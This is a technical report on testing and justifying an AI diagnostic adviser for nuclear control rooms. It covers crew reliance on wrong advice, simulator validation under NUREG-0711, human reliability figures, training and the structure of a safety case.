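| Right advice followed | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| Wrong advice followed | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| Difference | 40 points | 32 points | 62 points |

Explanation A makes crews more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong, while explanation B helps them tell good advice from bad. A could easily look better in a study that measured only average performance. If 96 per cent of the advice is right, crews make the right choice (following right advice or rejecting wrong advice) in 94.5 per cent of cases with A and 91.1 per cent with B.

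The planted errors have to be believable. If the display showed a failed reactor coolant pump while all the pumps were visibly running, crews would catch the error easily and look more careful than they are. Testers can take errors from the model's test results, since those are the mistakes crews would face.

It is harder to decide how often the advice should be wrong. If crews meet a wrong answer in every second run, they soon become suspicious and stop behaving as they would in the control room. A more realistic test gives each crew a long series of correct answers and then one wrong one, but this yields only one result per crew, because only the first wrong answer comes as a surprise. If six of ten crews follow the wrong advice, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 31 to 83 per cent.

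The adviser's accuracy is also worth varying, because people may adapt to it. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* used a suitable design to study people diagnosing anomalies with an AI agent. The researchers divided 30 people into groups with a high-, medium- or low-accuracy agent, and each person worked one session with explanations and one without. They counted correct diagnoses, measured the time taken and asked about trust.

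### Studies with licensed operators

INL gave licensed crews diagnostic advice from its Computerized Operator Support System (COSS). *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes two workshops in a full-scope simulator, with two crews in 2016 and a third in 2017. Each crew had three licensed operators, and all nine operators came from the same plant.

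In 2016, the crews dealt with a failed temperature controller that cut off the letdown line, which drains water from the reactor circuit for cleaning. They did this with the existing panels, with a modern digital display, and with the support system. The failure differed slightly between the existing panels and the support system. An experienced human factors consultant then led a discussion with each crew. The researchers relied on the crews' comments because they considered statistics from so few operators of limited value.

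The 2017 workshop used live diagnoses from Argonne's PRO-AID tool. PRO-AID detected a small leak in the letdown line within 18 seconds, whereas the plant's alarms would have taken 26 minutes. It could not locate the fault exactly or distinguish a break from a blockage. In another run, a pump seal leaked too little to set off any alarm, and the operators diagnosed it within two minutes after PRO-AID pointed them to the pump.

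The operators liked the early warnings but saw dangers in them. They thought highlighting a suspect component could draw attention away from the most useful evidence, which in the letdown leak was the reduced flow. When they had computer-based procedures at the panels, they reported a "keyhole effect", in which they concentrated on the procedure and neglected other information. They also wanted to see how PRO-AID reached its conclusions so that they could check them.

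In both the letdown leak and the seal leak, the system was warning of a real fault. The results therefore support the case for early detection but do not measure how often operators would follow a false diagnosis. When a version of the system for the turbine judged a sensor to be faulty, it replaced the reading with its own estimate and displayed a message about the change. If the judgement were wrong, the operator would lose a true reading that could have exposed the mistake. Displaying both values would avoid this.

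In INL's later work on the pump-diagnosis interface, participants in an early evaluation treated the model as one more source of information and were more likely to follow it once they could check other data. Walker and colleagues call this "trust but verify" and connect it with the industry's habit of never relying on a single source. They proposed an experiment in which each participant would decide whether to delay or perform maintenance, sometimes with the model's recommendation and sometimes without it, while everything else on the screen stayed the same. This would isolate the effect of the advice and, if some recommendations were wrong, also measure over-reliance.

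INL later developed the interface into a program called VIPER. According to *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, its user studies with nuclear experts were meant to prepare people and organisations for AI "by building trust". An owner deciding whether a control room is safe needs a different goal, because more trust helps only where the system is trustworthy.

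The strongest experimental work with licensed crews comes from researchers linked to the Halden project in Norway. They study transparency, which here means showing operators what the automation is doing and why. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in a full-scope simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the activity of automatic devices that control or protect individual components. In the third, the automation carried out procedures by itself and had its own display, and the experiment did not find the same benefit.

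An AI adviser is more like the procedure automation than a valve interlock, because it works on the state of the whole plant. But it leaves the actions to the crew, so neither result transfers directly. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) also reviewed tests of a popular model for designing transparent computer agents, mostly in military tasks. Showing more of the agent's reasoning sometimes improved performance and trust, but the effects on workload and awareness were weak or inconsistent. The results were also hard to combine because the displays differed so much between experiments.

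### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Many explanations of a neural network list the signals that contributed most to its answer. A common method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payment among players. Suppose the network gives a tube rupture a probability of 0.10 without readings of either steam-line radiation or pressure in the reactor circuit. Adding radiation alone raises this to 0.50, pressure alone to 0.20, and both together to 0.80. Radiation adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes after pressure, so its contribution is the average, 0.50. Pressure adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, which averages 0.20. The two contributions add up to the total rise of 0.70.

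Najar and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, applied this method to a network that uses ten signals from a simulator to classify coolant leaks as small, medium or large and to predict the highest temperature of the fuel cladding. Steam generator pressure contributed most to both outputs, which they considered physically reasonable. They concluded that the explanations established operators' trust, but no operators took part. The network was also wrong on about 6 per cent of the test data, and SHAP would produce the same kind of list of contributions for each of those errors. *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* uses a second model to rate how trustworthy each diagnosis is, based on such contributions. This could be useful, but only if the second model gives wrong diagnoses a lower rating.

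An explanation can help a crew reject bad advice if it leads to something the crew can check. Suppose the assistant displays "small coolant leak" and gives zero steam-line radiation as the main reason. An operator who knows the radiation monitor is unreliable can ask for a sample from the steam generator. If the assistant instead gives falling pressure as the main reason, the explanation is true but doesn't help the crew tell a small leak from a steam generator tube rupture, because pressure falls in both.

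The best data on this question come from medicine. In a randomised study that Stein describes, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases with and without AI. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when the AI also gave explanations. The 2.2-point difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. The clinicians were not handling an emergency while they read, so a control room crew in an emergency might make even less use of explanations.

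Other research is more favourable. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports the improvement stated in its title. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (*Adaptable Automation Transparency*) found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, and that letting them choose how much to see gave no further benefit. In a simplified ship-navigation task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (*Transparent systems, opaque results*, 2025) told participants beforehand which features of the task an imperfect aid took into account. Participants then followed the aid more often and performed better. This is a benefit if the aid is usually right, but explanation A in the table above also increased compliance.

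These results suggest that explanations can improve decisions when people have the time and the means to check them. None of them shows that a list of influential signals would stop a nuclear crew from following a wrong diagnosis. Cho and Lee (2026) note in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that researchers have said little about how to present AI diagnoses to operators. An owner who wants to claim that an explanation protects the crew has to measure both rates with the actual display.

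### What a confidence score adds

A confidence score helps the crew only if wrong answers usually get lower scores than right ones. Suppose three-quarters of the assistant's wrong answers are labelled "low confidence" and the rest "high confidence". Crews follow 40 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second, so they follow half of the wrong answers overall. If they would follow 60 per cent without any label, the score has helped. But in a scenario where the model is overconfident and labels every wrong answer "high confidence", crews follow 80 per cent, more than they would without the score.

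Models are most likely to be overconfident on unfamiliar data, when the crew most needs a warning. Walker and colleagues used four models to predict a temperature difference in a plant's cooling-water system and tested them on unusual data. A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, but for three of the models it did so less than half of the time, and at most 12 per cent of the time for the data furthest from the training set. The researchers therefore recommend telling users how unfamiliar the input is as well as how confident the model is.

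People can also misread a score. In INL's early evaluation, the screen showed a diagnosis with a confidence level of low, medium or high. A reader might take "healthy, low" to mean that the pump was in poor health. For the next experiment, the researchers replaced this display with a plain recommendation to delay or perform maintenance, to prevent confusion. In 2025, Yamani and colleagues were running experiments on how colour-coded confidence affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements.

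With the example assistant, the crew would see only scores between 0.80 and 1, and these would be misleading at low power. The owner would therefore do better to leave the scores off the screen and show clearly when the assistant abstains.

### When advice does more harm than good

The accuracy of the AI and the reliance of the crew together determine whether the assistant helps. Suppose that a crew working alone makes the wrong diagnosis in 5 per cent of events. With the assistant, it errs in 1 per cent of events when the AI is right and in 60 per cent when the AI is wrong. All these numbers are invented. If the AI is right in a share *a* of events, the total error rate is

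*a* × 0.01 + (1 − *a*) × 0.60

At an accuracy of 96 per cent, the crew's error rate with the assistant is 0.0096 + 0.0240, or about 3.4 per cent, which is lower than its rate without the assistant. More than two-thirds of the remaining errors come from the 4 per cent of events in which the AI is wrong. For small leaks at low power, where the assistant was right in only 70 per cent of runs, the error rate is 0.007 + 0.180, or 18.7 per cent, almost four times the crew's rate alone. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives *a* = 0.55/0.59, so the crew makes more errors with the assistant than without it when the assistant's accuracy is below about 93 per cent.

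The 18.7 per cent figure applies if the assistant displays a wrong diagnosis whenever it misses the right one. If it instead abstains in half of those cases, and the crew then errs at its usual rate of 5 per cent, the total falls to about 10.5 per cent, which is still about twice the rate of the crew alone.

The break-even point depends heavily on how often crews go wrong when the AI does.

| Crew error rate when the AI is wrong | Total at 96% accuracy | Total at 70% accuracy | Accuracy below which the assistant does harm |
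|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.4% | 18.7% | 93% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 9.7% | 86% |
| 15% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 71% |

Halving the crew's error rate when the advice is wrong, from 60 to 30 per cent, helps about as much as halving the AI's errors by raising its accuracy from 96 to 98 per cent. Either change would bring the total error rate to about 2.2 per cent. For an owner who has run out of simulated data, better training and a better display may be the cheaper improvement, but they must not make crews reject too much good advice. At 96 per cent accuracy, the gain would disappear if the crew's error rate when the advice is right rose from 1 to more than about 2.3 per cent.

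Complacency can cancel an improvement in the model. If accuracy rises from 96 to 97 per cent, but crews respond by checking less and err in 80 per cent of the events the AI gets wrong, their overall error rate stays at 3.4 per cent. Loss of skill raises crews' error rate when they work alone, which matters whenever the assistant abstains or breaks down. An owner who measures these rates only once, before installation, will not notice either change.

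The calculation also assumes that crews working alone err equally often in every kind of event, but an event that confuses the AI may confuse people too. If unaided crews misdiagnosed 20 per cent of small leaks at low power, an assistant with a total of 18.7 per cent would slightly reduce errors there. The owner therefore has to test unaided crews on the assistant's weakest scenarios rather than rely on an average. The 60 per cent also needs measuring, and none of the studies with licensed operators described here gives a figure for it.

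Bye's self-described "wild idea" for keeping operators alert is to have a language model mix good and bad advice at random so that they always have to think. If the example assistant deliberately spoiled one answer in ten in a working control room, its accuracy would fall from 96 to about 86 per cent, and the total error rate would rise from 3.4 to 9 per cent at the same level of reliance. To get back to 3.4 per cent, crews would have to cut their error rate when the advice is wrong from 60 to about 18 per cent. The idea suits simulator training much better, because a crew that follows bad advice there damages nothing and an instructor can explain the mistake afterwards.

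## Testing crews and the AI together in a simulator

An owner has to watch crews use the example assistant to learn how often they follow its mistakes. The nuclear industry already tests new control rooms this way, by having licensed operators handle simulated events with the complete design. The main US guide for judging such tests is the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, Revision 3, 2012).

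NUREG-0711 is not binding. It describes the practices that NRC staff accept for meeting the rule that a control room must reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles. An owner who installs the assistant under 10 CFR 50.59 does not submit this work for approval. Following the guide is still sensible, because an inspector who later questions the decision will probably judge it by the same criteria.

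### What US reviewers look for

NUREG-0711 divides the work into twelve elements. A plant company first sets up a qualified team with a plan (programme management) and collects problems from earlier designs (operating experience review). It then decides what people and automation will each do (function allocation), works out what information and controls each task needs (task analysis), sets the number and qualifications of staff, and identifies the human actions that matter most to safety. From these analyses it designs the displays and controls, the procedures and the training. It then carries out verification and validation, checks that the installed system matches the tested one (design implementation), and monitors human performance once the plant is running.

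Verification and validation starts with a sample of operating conditions, because nobody can test every event on every screen. NRC staff expect the sample to include normal operation, accidents and failed instruments, tasks with and without a detailed procedure, and conditions that provoke errors, such as a sudden jump in workload. For a modification, the sample only has to cover the tasks it affects. The guide warns against filling the sample with textbook accidents or events that are easy to run. One of its examples, a tube rupture in which the radiation monitors on the steam side have failed, would be a good test of the assistant. The crew and the assistant would both lose the main sign of a rupture, and the remaining signs could have other causes.

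Task support verification compares the control room's equipment with the task analysis. A missing display is a discrepancy, and so is a display that no task needs, because it adds clutter. The example assistant could count as an unneeded display, since its owner maintains that crews can do everything without it. The owner can resolve this by making it one of the shift technical advisor's tasks to compare diagnoses, and analysing what that task requires.

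Design verification compares the displays with human factors guidelines. The NRC's guidelines are in NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues updated in January 2026. Its 15 sections cover subjects including alarms, computer-based procedures, automation and failing displays. A reviewer could use them to check whether a frozen screen looks different from a working one. Design verification is strict, because a single departure from a guideline counts as a discrepancy. But it cannot show whether a crew will believe a wrong diagnosis that is easy to read.

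Testing crews and the AI together requires integrated system validation, in which trained crews use the complete design in simulated events. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) discusses the method in detail. NUREG-0711 calls for this test when a modification may change people's tasks, make them more demanding, or interact with other displays in ways that degrade performance. Even if the assistant adds only one screen, an owner would have a weak case for skipping the test, because the assistant could change the crew's diagnosis.

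The company then assesses the discrepancies from all these checks, individually and in combination, decides which to correct, and tests the corrections for new problems. For example, a flashing border that makes an abstention easier to notice might distract operators from a more important alarm. If a crew fails a pass/fail criterion, the company has to resolve the cause before it accepts the design.

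IEC 61771, published in 1995, is the international counterpart to NUREG-0711 for verifying and validating main control rooms. It adds detailed verification and validation requirements to IEC 60964, the general standard on control room design. An owner who has followed NUREG-0711 will have done much of the same work, but a regulator or licence may still require them to show compliance with IEC 61771.

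Neither NUREG-0711 nor the 1995 standard was written with today's AI in mind. The new edition of NUREG-0700 adds a section on how displays work together to support a crew and makes minor updates elsewhere, but its summary of changes does not mention AI. Crew tests can still be used, because they measure what people do with a display, whatever software produces it. The more serious gap is that the guides give no method for choosing which of an AI system's errors to show the crews.

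### How Part 53 scales the review

Companies that want to build new reactors in the US can apply under 10 CFR Part 53, which the NRC finalised in 2026. Its binding text on human factors is *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). It requires a concept of operations, an account of which safety functions people and automation perform, and a staffing plan. It also requires direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, which the operators at Three Mile Island lacked.

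Part 53 distinguishes plants that can deal with accidents without operator action ("self-reliant") from those that need it ("interaction-dependent"). According to *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), this classification is key to how broad and deep the human factors work has to be.

NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024), a draft of the staff guidance, explains that the full NUREG-0711 review may not suit these plants because the NRC developed it for large water-cooled reactors. The full review could require more than a lower-risk design justifies and still miss what is unusual about that design. The draft therefore has reviewers build a plan in five steps. They describe the plant and how people will run it, identify the features that may need review, select which of the company's human factors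 activities to examine, choose the standards to apply, and combine these choices into a plan with methods and a schedule.

If a company put an adviser like the example assistant in an interaction-dependent plant whose operators have to isolate a leaking steam generator, reviewers would probably pick out the diagnosis task and examine the crew tests closely. In a self-reliant plant, they might ask only whether wrong advice could lead someone to disable a safety feature. The example assistant serves an existing large reactor, so the full guide is still the better model for testing it.

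### A test plan for the example assistant

The owner recruits eight crews of licensed operators, plus a ninth for a pilot study. A single reactor commonly has five or six crews, so some have to come from a sister unit. NRC criteria exclude people who helped to design the system, took part in earlier evaluations or were chosen because they perform well. The testers must also be independent of the designers. Before the test, the crews practise with the assistant on events that are not in the test until their performance stops improving.

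Each crew completes ten runs in a full-scope simulator. All the figures in this plan are invented.

| Runs per crew | Event | What the assistant does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tube rupture | Stays dark | Measure the crew alone |
| 1 | Tube rupture with a failed radiation monitor | Stays dark | Measure the crew alone on a harder event |
| 5 | Tube rupture and four other events | Names the right event | See whether the assistant helps or gets in the way |
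| 1 | Tube rupture with a failed radiation monitor | Displays "small coolant leak" | See whether the crew catches the error |
| 1 | Large leak with loss of off-site power | Abstains | See whether the crew carries on without it |
| 1 | Steam line break | Names the right event, then goes dark four minutes after the trip | See whether the crew loses time or its place in the procedure |

The simulator tests include both kinds of tube rupture, each with and without the assistant. If crews faced the harder rupture only with the assistant, nobody could tell whether a crew that missed it had followed bad advice or would have missed it anyway.

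Crews would recognise an exact repeat, so versions A and B differ in which steam generator is damaged and in the starting power. Four crews handle version A with the assistant and version B without it, and the other four do the reverse. NUREG-0711 recommends this kind of balancing over random assignment, which evens out differences only when there are many crews. The order of runs also varies, except that the assistant's wrong diagnosis always comes after at least three correct ones, so that the crews have some reason to believe it.

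The wrong diagnosis should come from the real model if possible because, under the guide, simulated displays should work as they will in the plant. The testers can search the model's earlier results for a rupture it mislabeled and repeat that event. But an operator who starts a pump in the first two minutes changes the signals, and the model may then give the right diagnosis. The testers therefore keep a scripted display ready and record when they use it.

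#### Measures and pass criteria

NUREG-0711 separates pass/fail measures, which determine whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help explain the results. The owner sets both before the first run. For example, if the plant's safety analysis assumes that crews isolate a ruptured steam generator within 25 minutes, meeting that limit could be a pass/fail measure.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Criterion |
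|---|---|---|
| Plant outcome | Simulator records | Pass/fail: every crew isolates the ruptured generator within 22 minutes, and no crew isolates a healthy one |
| Time to correct diagnosis | Recording of the supervisor's announcement | Pass/fail: with correct advice, the average is no more than one minute slower than without the assistant |
| Workload | Questionnaire after each run, scored from 0 to 100 | Diagnostic: investigate an average rise of more than 10 points |
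| Situation awareness | Questions about the state of the plant during a pause | Diagnostic: investigate if crews answer fewer correctly than without the assistant |

The 22-minute limit includes a three-minute margin, which NUREG-0711 calls for because performance may vary more in real operation than in a test. The other criteria use the existing control room as a benchmark. They show whether the assistant makes anything worse, but they could miss a problem that the existing control room also has.

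Situation awareness is how well the operators' understanding of the plant matches its actual state. To measure it, the testers pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask, for example, which steam generator's level is rising. The pause can prompt people to think about the answer, so the testers pause at the same points in runs with and without the assistant.

In the scenarios where the AI abstains or the display is lost, the testers also record how long anyone attends to the screen instead of the plant. If the shift technical advisor spends five minutes restarting a computer, the crew has no independent observer during that time, even if it reaches the right diagnosis. An earlier NRC study looked at how displays can help crews detect and manage such failures, and its guidance has been part of NUREG-0700 since 2020.

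### What eight crews can show

Suppose all eight crews catch the wrong diagnosis and isolate the right generator in time. As with the software's failure-free test runs, the lowest success rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence follows from

*p*⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

A perfect result therefore supports only the claim that at least 69 per cent of crews would succeed. If one crew fails, the figure drops to 53 per cent. To support a claim of 90 per cent, the owner would need to test 29 crews without a failure, which is more crews than most plants have.

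The 80 runs are not 80 independent results. A crew that always checks the radiation monitors will probably do so in every rupture, so repeating the event with that crew mostly measures the same habit again.

Small tests can also pass a bad display or fail a good one. If the display would mislead one crew in four, all eight crews would pass about 10 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of crews would succeed, at least one of the eight would fail about a third of the time. The owner will be tempted to blame such a failure on a weak crew, which is why NUREG-0711 requires an explanation and a resolution.

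Crews' times contain more information than a count of passes and failures. Suppose that with correct advice the eight crews isolate the generator in 17 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. Statistical tables give a multiplier of 3.19 for eight results, and 17 + 3.19 × 2.5 is just under 25. The owner can then claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of crews would meet the 25-minute limit, provided the times follow a bell curve. That assumption is reasonable when crews do the same things at different speeds. It fails when the advice is wrong, because a misled crew may take 40 minutes or isolate the wrong generator, which could not be predicted from the other seven crews' times.

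Eight crews are better suited to comparing two conditions. If the assistant made no difference, the chance that all eight would be faster with it is 1 in 256. Seven faster crews out of eight would still be fairly convincing, since a result at least that good would happen by chance 3.5 per cent of the time.

NRC staff therefore ask the company to document the logical as well as the statistical basis for its conclusion, rather than treating a successful validation as a measured success rate. The logical argument is roughly that the task analysis identified what crews need, the displays provide it, difficult and varied events revealed no unresolved failure, and the testers can explain how the crews succeeded. If recordings show that all eight crews rejected the example assistant's wrong diagnosis after checking the level in each steam generator, a reviewer has some reason to expect a ninth crew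 to do the same. The eight successes are much weaker evidence if three of the crews avoided the error only because they were slow to look at the assistant.

The assistant learned from simulated data, so it may work better in the simulator than in the plant. The crews also know that they are being tested. Both limitations weaken the argument, and testing more crews would not fix them. NUREG-0711 requires the company to document such limitations and their effect on its conclusions.

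### How human reliability analysis uses the results

A plant's probabilistic risk assessment combines the chances of equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often accidents could damage the core. Human reliability analysis supplies the human error probabilities, such as the chance that a crew will fail to isolate a ruptured steam generator. These probabilities are often around 1 in 100 or lower, which is too low to measure directly by testing eight crews. Analysts instead start with a standard figure and adjust it for the conditions.

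In SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, the starting probability of a wrong diagnosis is 1 per cent. The analyst multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, available time and display quality. A good display halves the probability, a poor one multiplies it by 10, and a misleading one by 50.

Suppose an analyst rates the assistant as a good display in the 96 per cent of events where it is right and a misleading one in the other 4 per cent. The probability of a wrong diagnosis is then 0.96 × 0.005 + 0.04 × 0.50, or about 2.5 per cent, which is worse than having no assistant. The factor of 50 may be too high, since the plant's other instruments still show its true condition. With a factor of 10, the total is 0.96 × 0.005 + 0.04 × 0.10, or about 0.9 per cent, slightly better than having no assistant.

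The crew test can help choose between these factors. If wrong advice misled half of all crews, the chance that all eight would resist it would be only 0.4 per cent. If it misled one in ten, the chance would be 43 per cent. Eight successes would therefore be strong evidence against the factor of 50, at least for the error the testers chose, but could not show that 10 was right.

An owner who claims no safety credit for the assistant should leave its benefit out of the analysis but still count its possible harm. With the factor of 10, this gives 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.10, or about 1.4 per cent. The plant must then show that it can accept a slightly higher figure than before.

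The test also checks the assumptions behind the numbers. NUREG-0711 asks companies to validate what the analysis assumes about important human actions, including how crews diagnose an event and decide what to do, before analysts finish the calculation. Many analyses assume that the shift technical advisor may catch a mistake by the rest of the crew. With the example assistant, the advisor has been looking at the AI's answer for six minutes when the supervisor announces a diagnosis. If the AI and the supervisor are wrong in the same way, the advisor is likely to confirm the mistake, and the analyst can no longer treat the advisor's check as independent.

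Bye thinks that most modern methods will still work for AI, because they start from what people have to do rather than from how the technology works. He also doubts that AI will introduce failure modes that ordinary automation does not. He may be right about the methods, but the multipliers come from experience with conventional equipment, such as gauges, which are often visibly broken when they fail, while a neural network's wrong diagnosis looks exactly like a right one. Until more crew tests have been done, analysts should show how their results change over a wide range of factors.

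### Training before first use

US rules already require plants to base staff training on an analysis of the job. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, explicitly covers shift supervisors and shift technical advisors. For crews using the example assistant, the analysis should produce learning objectives that an instructor can test.

Before first use, every operator should be able to name the eight events the assistant recognises and the conditions in which it is switched off. They should know that it cannot identify two events at once, that it reads some of the same sensors as the control panels, and that when it abstains, something unusual may be happening. The shift technical advisor also has to learn when to reveal the assistant's answer and how to raise a disagreement. Everyone needs to know what the screen looks like when it has failed.

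NRC criteria call for teaching these facts through actual tasks. An instructor might run a tube rupture with the assistant showing the wrong diagnosis, let the crew work through it, and then replay the moment when the steam generator levels first contradicted that diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses that crews made during the validation test are good material for this. NUREG-0711 also calls for training on equipment failures to cover why the equipment fails, how to notice the failure, and how to move smoothly to a backup. For the assistant, the backup is the crew's ordinary procedure.

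The training simulator needs its own copy of the assistant, and the owner has to update it at the same time as the plant's copy. Otherwise, crews will learn the behavior and weaknesses of a version the plant no longer uses.

### Staying able to work without it

Morrow and Hughes Green warn that skills fade when operators rarely use them, and recommend regular practice in realistic simulations. How much an AI adviser worsens this problem depends on how often crews use it. An alarm filter that runs on every shift can erode skills during ordinary work, but the example assistant runs only after a reactor trip. If a reactor has six crews and trips less than once a year, each crew will use the assistant in the plant less than once every six years on average, so nearly all of a crew's experience with it comes from the simulator. There, the owner decides how often it is switched on.

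Crews could reasonably train with the assistant's screen off in about two-thirds of events. In the rest, the assistant would mostly be right but would sometimes be wrong, abstain or fail. The exact share is a judgement, because no study of licensed crews has established the best one.

Licensed operators must already complete a requalification programme that includes written examinations and operating tests, according to the rules reproduced by FindLaw. An owner can require crews to pass the diagnostic parts of the operating test without the assistant, to the same standard as before it was introduced. The two dark runs in the validation test provide a baseline. If crews later take noticeably longer to diagnose similar ruptures unaided, the owner should increase unaided practice and find out what has changed. NRC staff expect plants to track performance and correct a decline before it compromises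 safety, but not to repeat the full validation periodically.

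## Making the safety case and controlling first use

The owner of the example assistant now has records from software tests, simulated accidents and crew trials. A reviewer still needs to see why these records justify putting the assistant in a control room. The owner explains this in a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear site licences require one. US rules do not use the term for a change of this size, but the same document could support an evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59.

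### Turning test results into an argument

Many British safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, "Crews isolate a ruptured steam generator in time even when the assistant is wrong" is a claim, and the simulator records of eight crews are evidence for it. The argument has to be a reason why results from eight crews and one planted error support a claim about all crews and all errors.

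*Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, from ONR and the Environment Agency, describes a template that Adelard wrote for a UK trial in 2023. The template's top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Nobody can test that directly, so the template replaces it with the claim that the system meets its requirements, both at the start and in the future. This works only if the requirements are complete enough that meeting them makes the system safe. If the example assistant's requirements limit wrong diagnoses but not how long a frozen screen may distract the crew, the assistant could meet every requirement and still do harm.

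The main claims for the example assistant might look like this.

| Claim | Main evidence | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot disturb any plant system. | Inspection and testing of the data link | Conventional equipment |
| The screen can show only nine fixed results. | Review and testing of the display code | Conventional software |
| The assistant rarely reports a small leak during a tube rupture. | Simulated ruptures and tests of the checking rules | The AI and conventional rules |
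| It usually abstains on unfamiliar events. | Tests with events absent from the training data | The AI |
| Crews respond in time when it is wrong. | Simulator tests with planted errors | The crew, the procedures and other instruments |
| Crews respond in time when it is dark. | Simulator tests without the assistant | The crew and the procedures |
| It helps crews to diagnose events. | Comparison of crews with and without it | The AI and the crew |
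| These claims stay true after installation. | Monitoring, change control and rules for withdrawal | The owner's organisation |

A reviewer can cross out every claim that rests on the AI and ask whether the plant would still be safe. The remaining claims still depend on the model, even though they seem to show that the plant would be safe without it. In the earlier human reliability example, the crew had a 1 per cent chance of a wrong diagnosis when the assistant was right and a 10 per cent chance when it was wrong. If the plant can accept a 2 per cent chance overall, the assistant has to be right in at least 89 per cent of events. The owner should state that figure in the safety case, because the argument fails if the assistant is right less often.

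Adelard lists three claims that could justify an AI component: the rest of the system tolerates its failures, something else prevents those failures from causing harm, or the AI removes more serious risks than it adds. A wrong diagnosis can mislead a crew, so the owner of the example assistant cannot simply make the first claim. The owner has to show that other layers of protection stop most errors and that the assistant's benefit outweighs the risk from the remaining ones. Restricting the assistant to safe outputs does not show a benefit because, as Adelard points out, even a random number generator could have outputs that are all safe.

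### Layers around an unproved model

Defence in depth uses several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. For an AI adviser, this lets a reviewer rely on equipment that engineers already know how to assess.

The plant's signals reach the example assistant through a data diode, which has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back. An inspector can confirm this from the hardware without knowing anything about neural networks. However, the receiver cannot request lost data, so the sending computer must number each second's readings, and the assistant must abstain if any are missing.

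Other software then monitors the model. Adelard distinguishes between monitors of the model's inputs, its internal state and its outputs. For the example assistant, an input monitor checks that the reactor was above the minimum power before the trip and that every reading is physically possible. An internal monitor might use the network's confidence score, but Adelard warns that it depends on the model and has the same weaknesses. An output monitor applies fixed rules, such as the one that withholds "small coolant leak" while a steam-line radiation monitor is in alarm.

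No conventional program can check every answer the AI gives; if one could, the owner would install it instead of the AI. The rules therefore target a few dangerous mistakes.

A physics calculation can catch some mistakes that the radiation rule misses. Suppose the reactor circuit is losing 25 kilograms of water a second, calculated from the flows in and out and the falling water level, corrected for cooling. Steam generator B receives 30 kilograms of feedwater a second and sends out 20 as steam, so it should gain 10, but its level indicates that it is gaining 33. The extra 23 kilograms nearly match the loss, so the water is probably passing into the steam generator through a broken tube. The calculation then blocks a diagnosis of a small leak elsewhere. But levels swing sharply after a trip, and if the error is 10 kilograms a second, the check will miss small ruptures.

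Layers also help less when they fail for the same reason. Suppose the network mistakes 1 rupture in 200 for a small leak, and the radiation rule blocks 90 per cent of these errors when the radiation monitor works. If the monitor always worked, the crew would see the error in 1 rupture in 2,000. If a failed monitor causes half of the network's errors, the rule blocks only 45 per cent of them, and the crew sees the error in about 1 rupture in 360. The water calculation uses other sensors, and if it catches 80 per cent of the remaining errors, the rate falls to about 1 in 1,800.

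The last layer is the crew's existing procedures. Adelard expects that an AI component will seldom have a conventional backup, so a person will usually have to take over when it fails. The example assistant avoids this handover because the crew follows its procedures from the start and continues with them if the screen goes blank.

### Whether the crew's check is independent

The safety case will probably also count the crew as a layer of protection. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 4 per cent of events and a crew working alone is wrong in 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.2 per cent of events. But if the crew sees the assistant's answer first and follows wrong advice 60 per cent of the time, both would be wrong in 2.4 per cent of events, and the crew would stop only 40 per cent of the assistant's errors instead of 95 per cent.

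Hiding the assistant's answer from the crew removes much of this dependence. Some remains because some events are hard for both people and software, and both may rely on data from the same failed sensor. If crews working alone misdiagnose 15 per cent of the events that the assistant gets wrong, both are wrong in 0.6 per cent of all events, three times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

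In the concept of operations, the shift technical advisor sees the AI's answer about six minutes before the crew does, and can influence the crew with a single question. A stronger design hides the answer from everyone until someone enters the supervisor's diagnosis, then shows whether the two agree. Conventional software can enforce the delay and record the times, so a reviewer can test whether the delay works. This adds a task at a busy moment, and the owner would have to repeat the crew tests because the advisor's job has changed.

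When the crew's diagnosis differs from the assistant's, the concept of operations calls for another instrument check. The crew should change its diagnosis only on the result of that check, because if it also counts the assistant's answer as evidence, it may abandon a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

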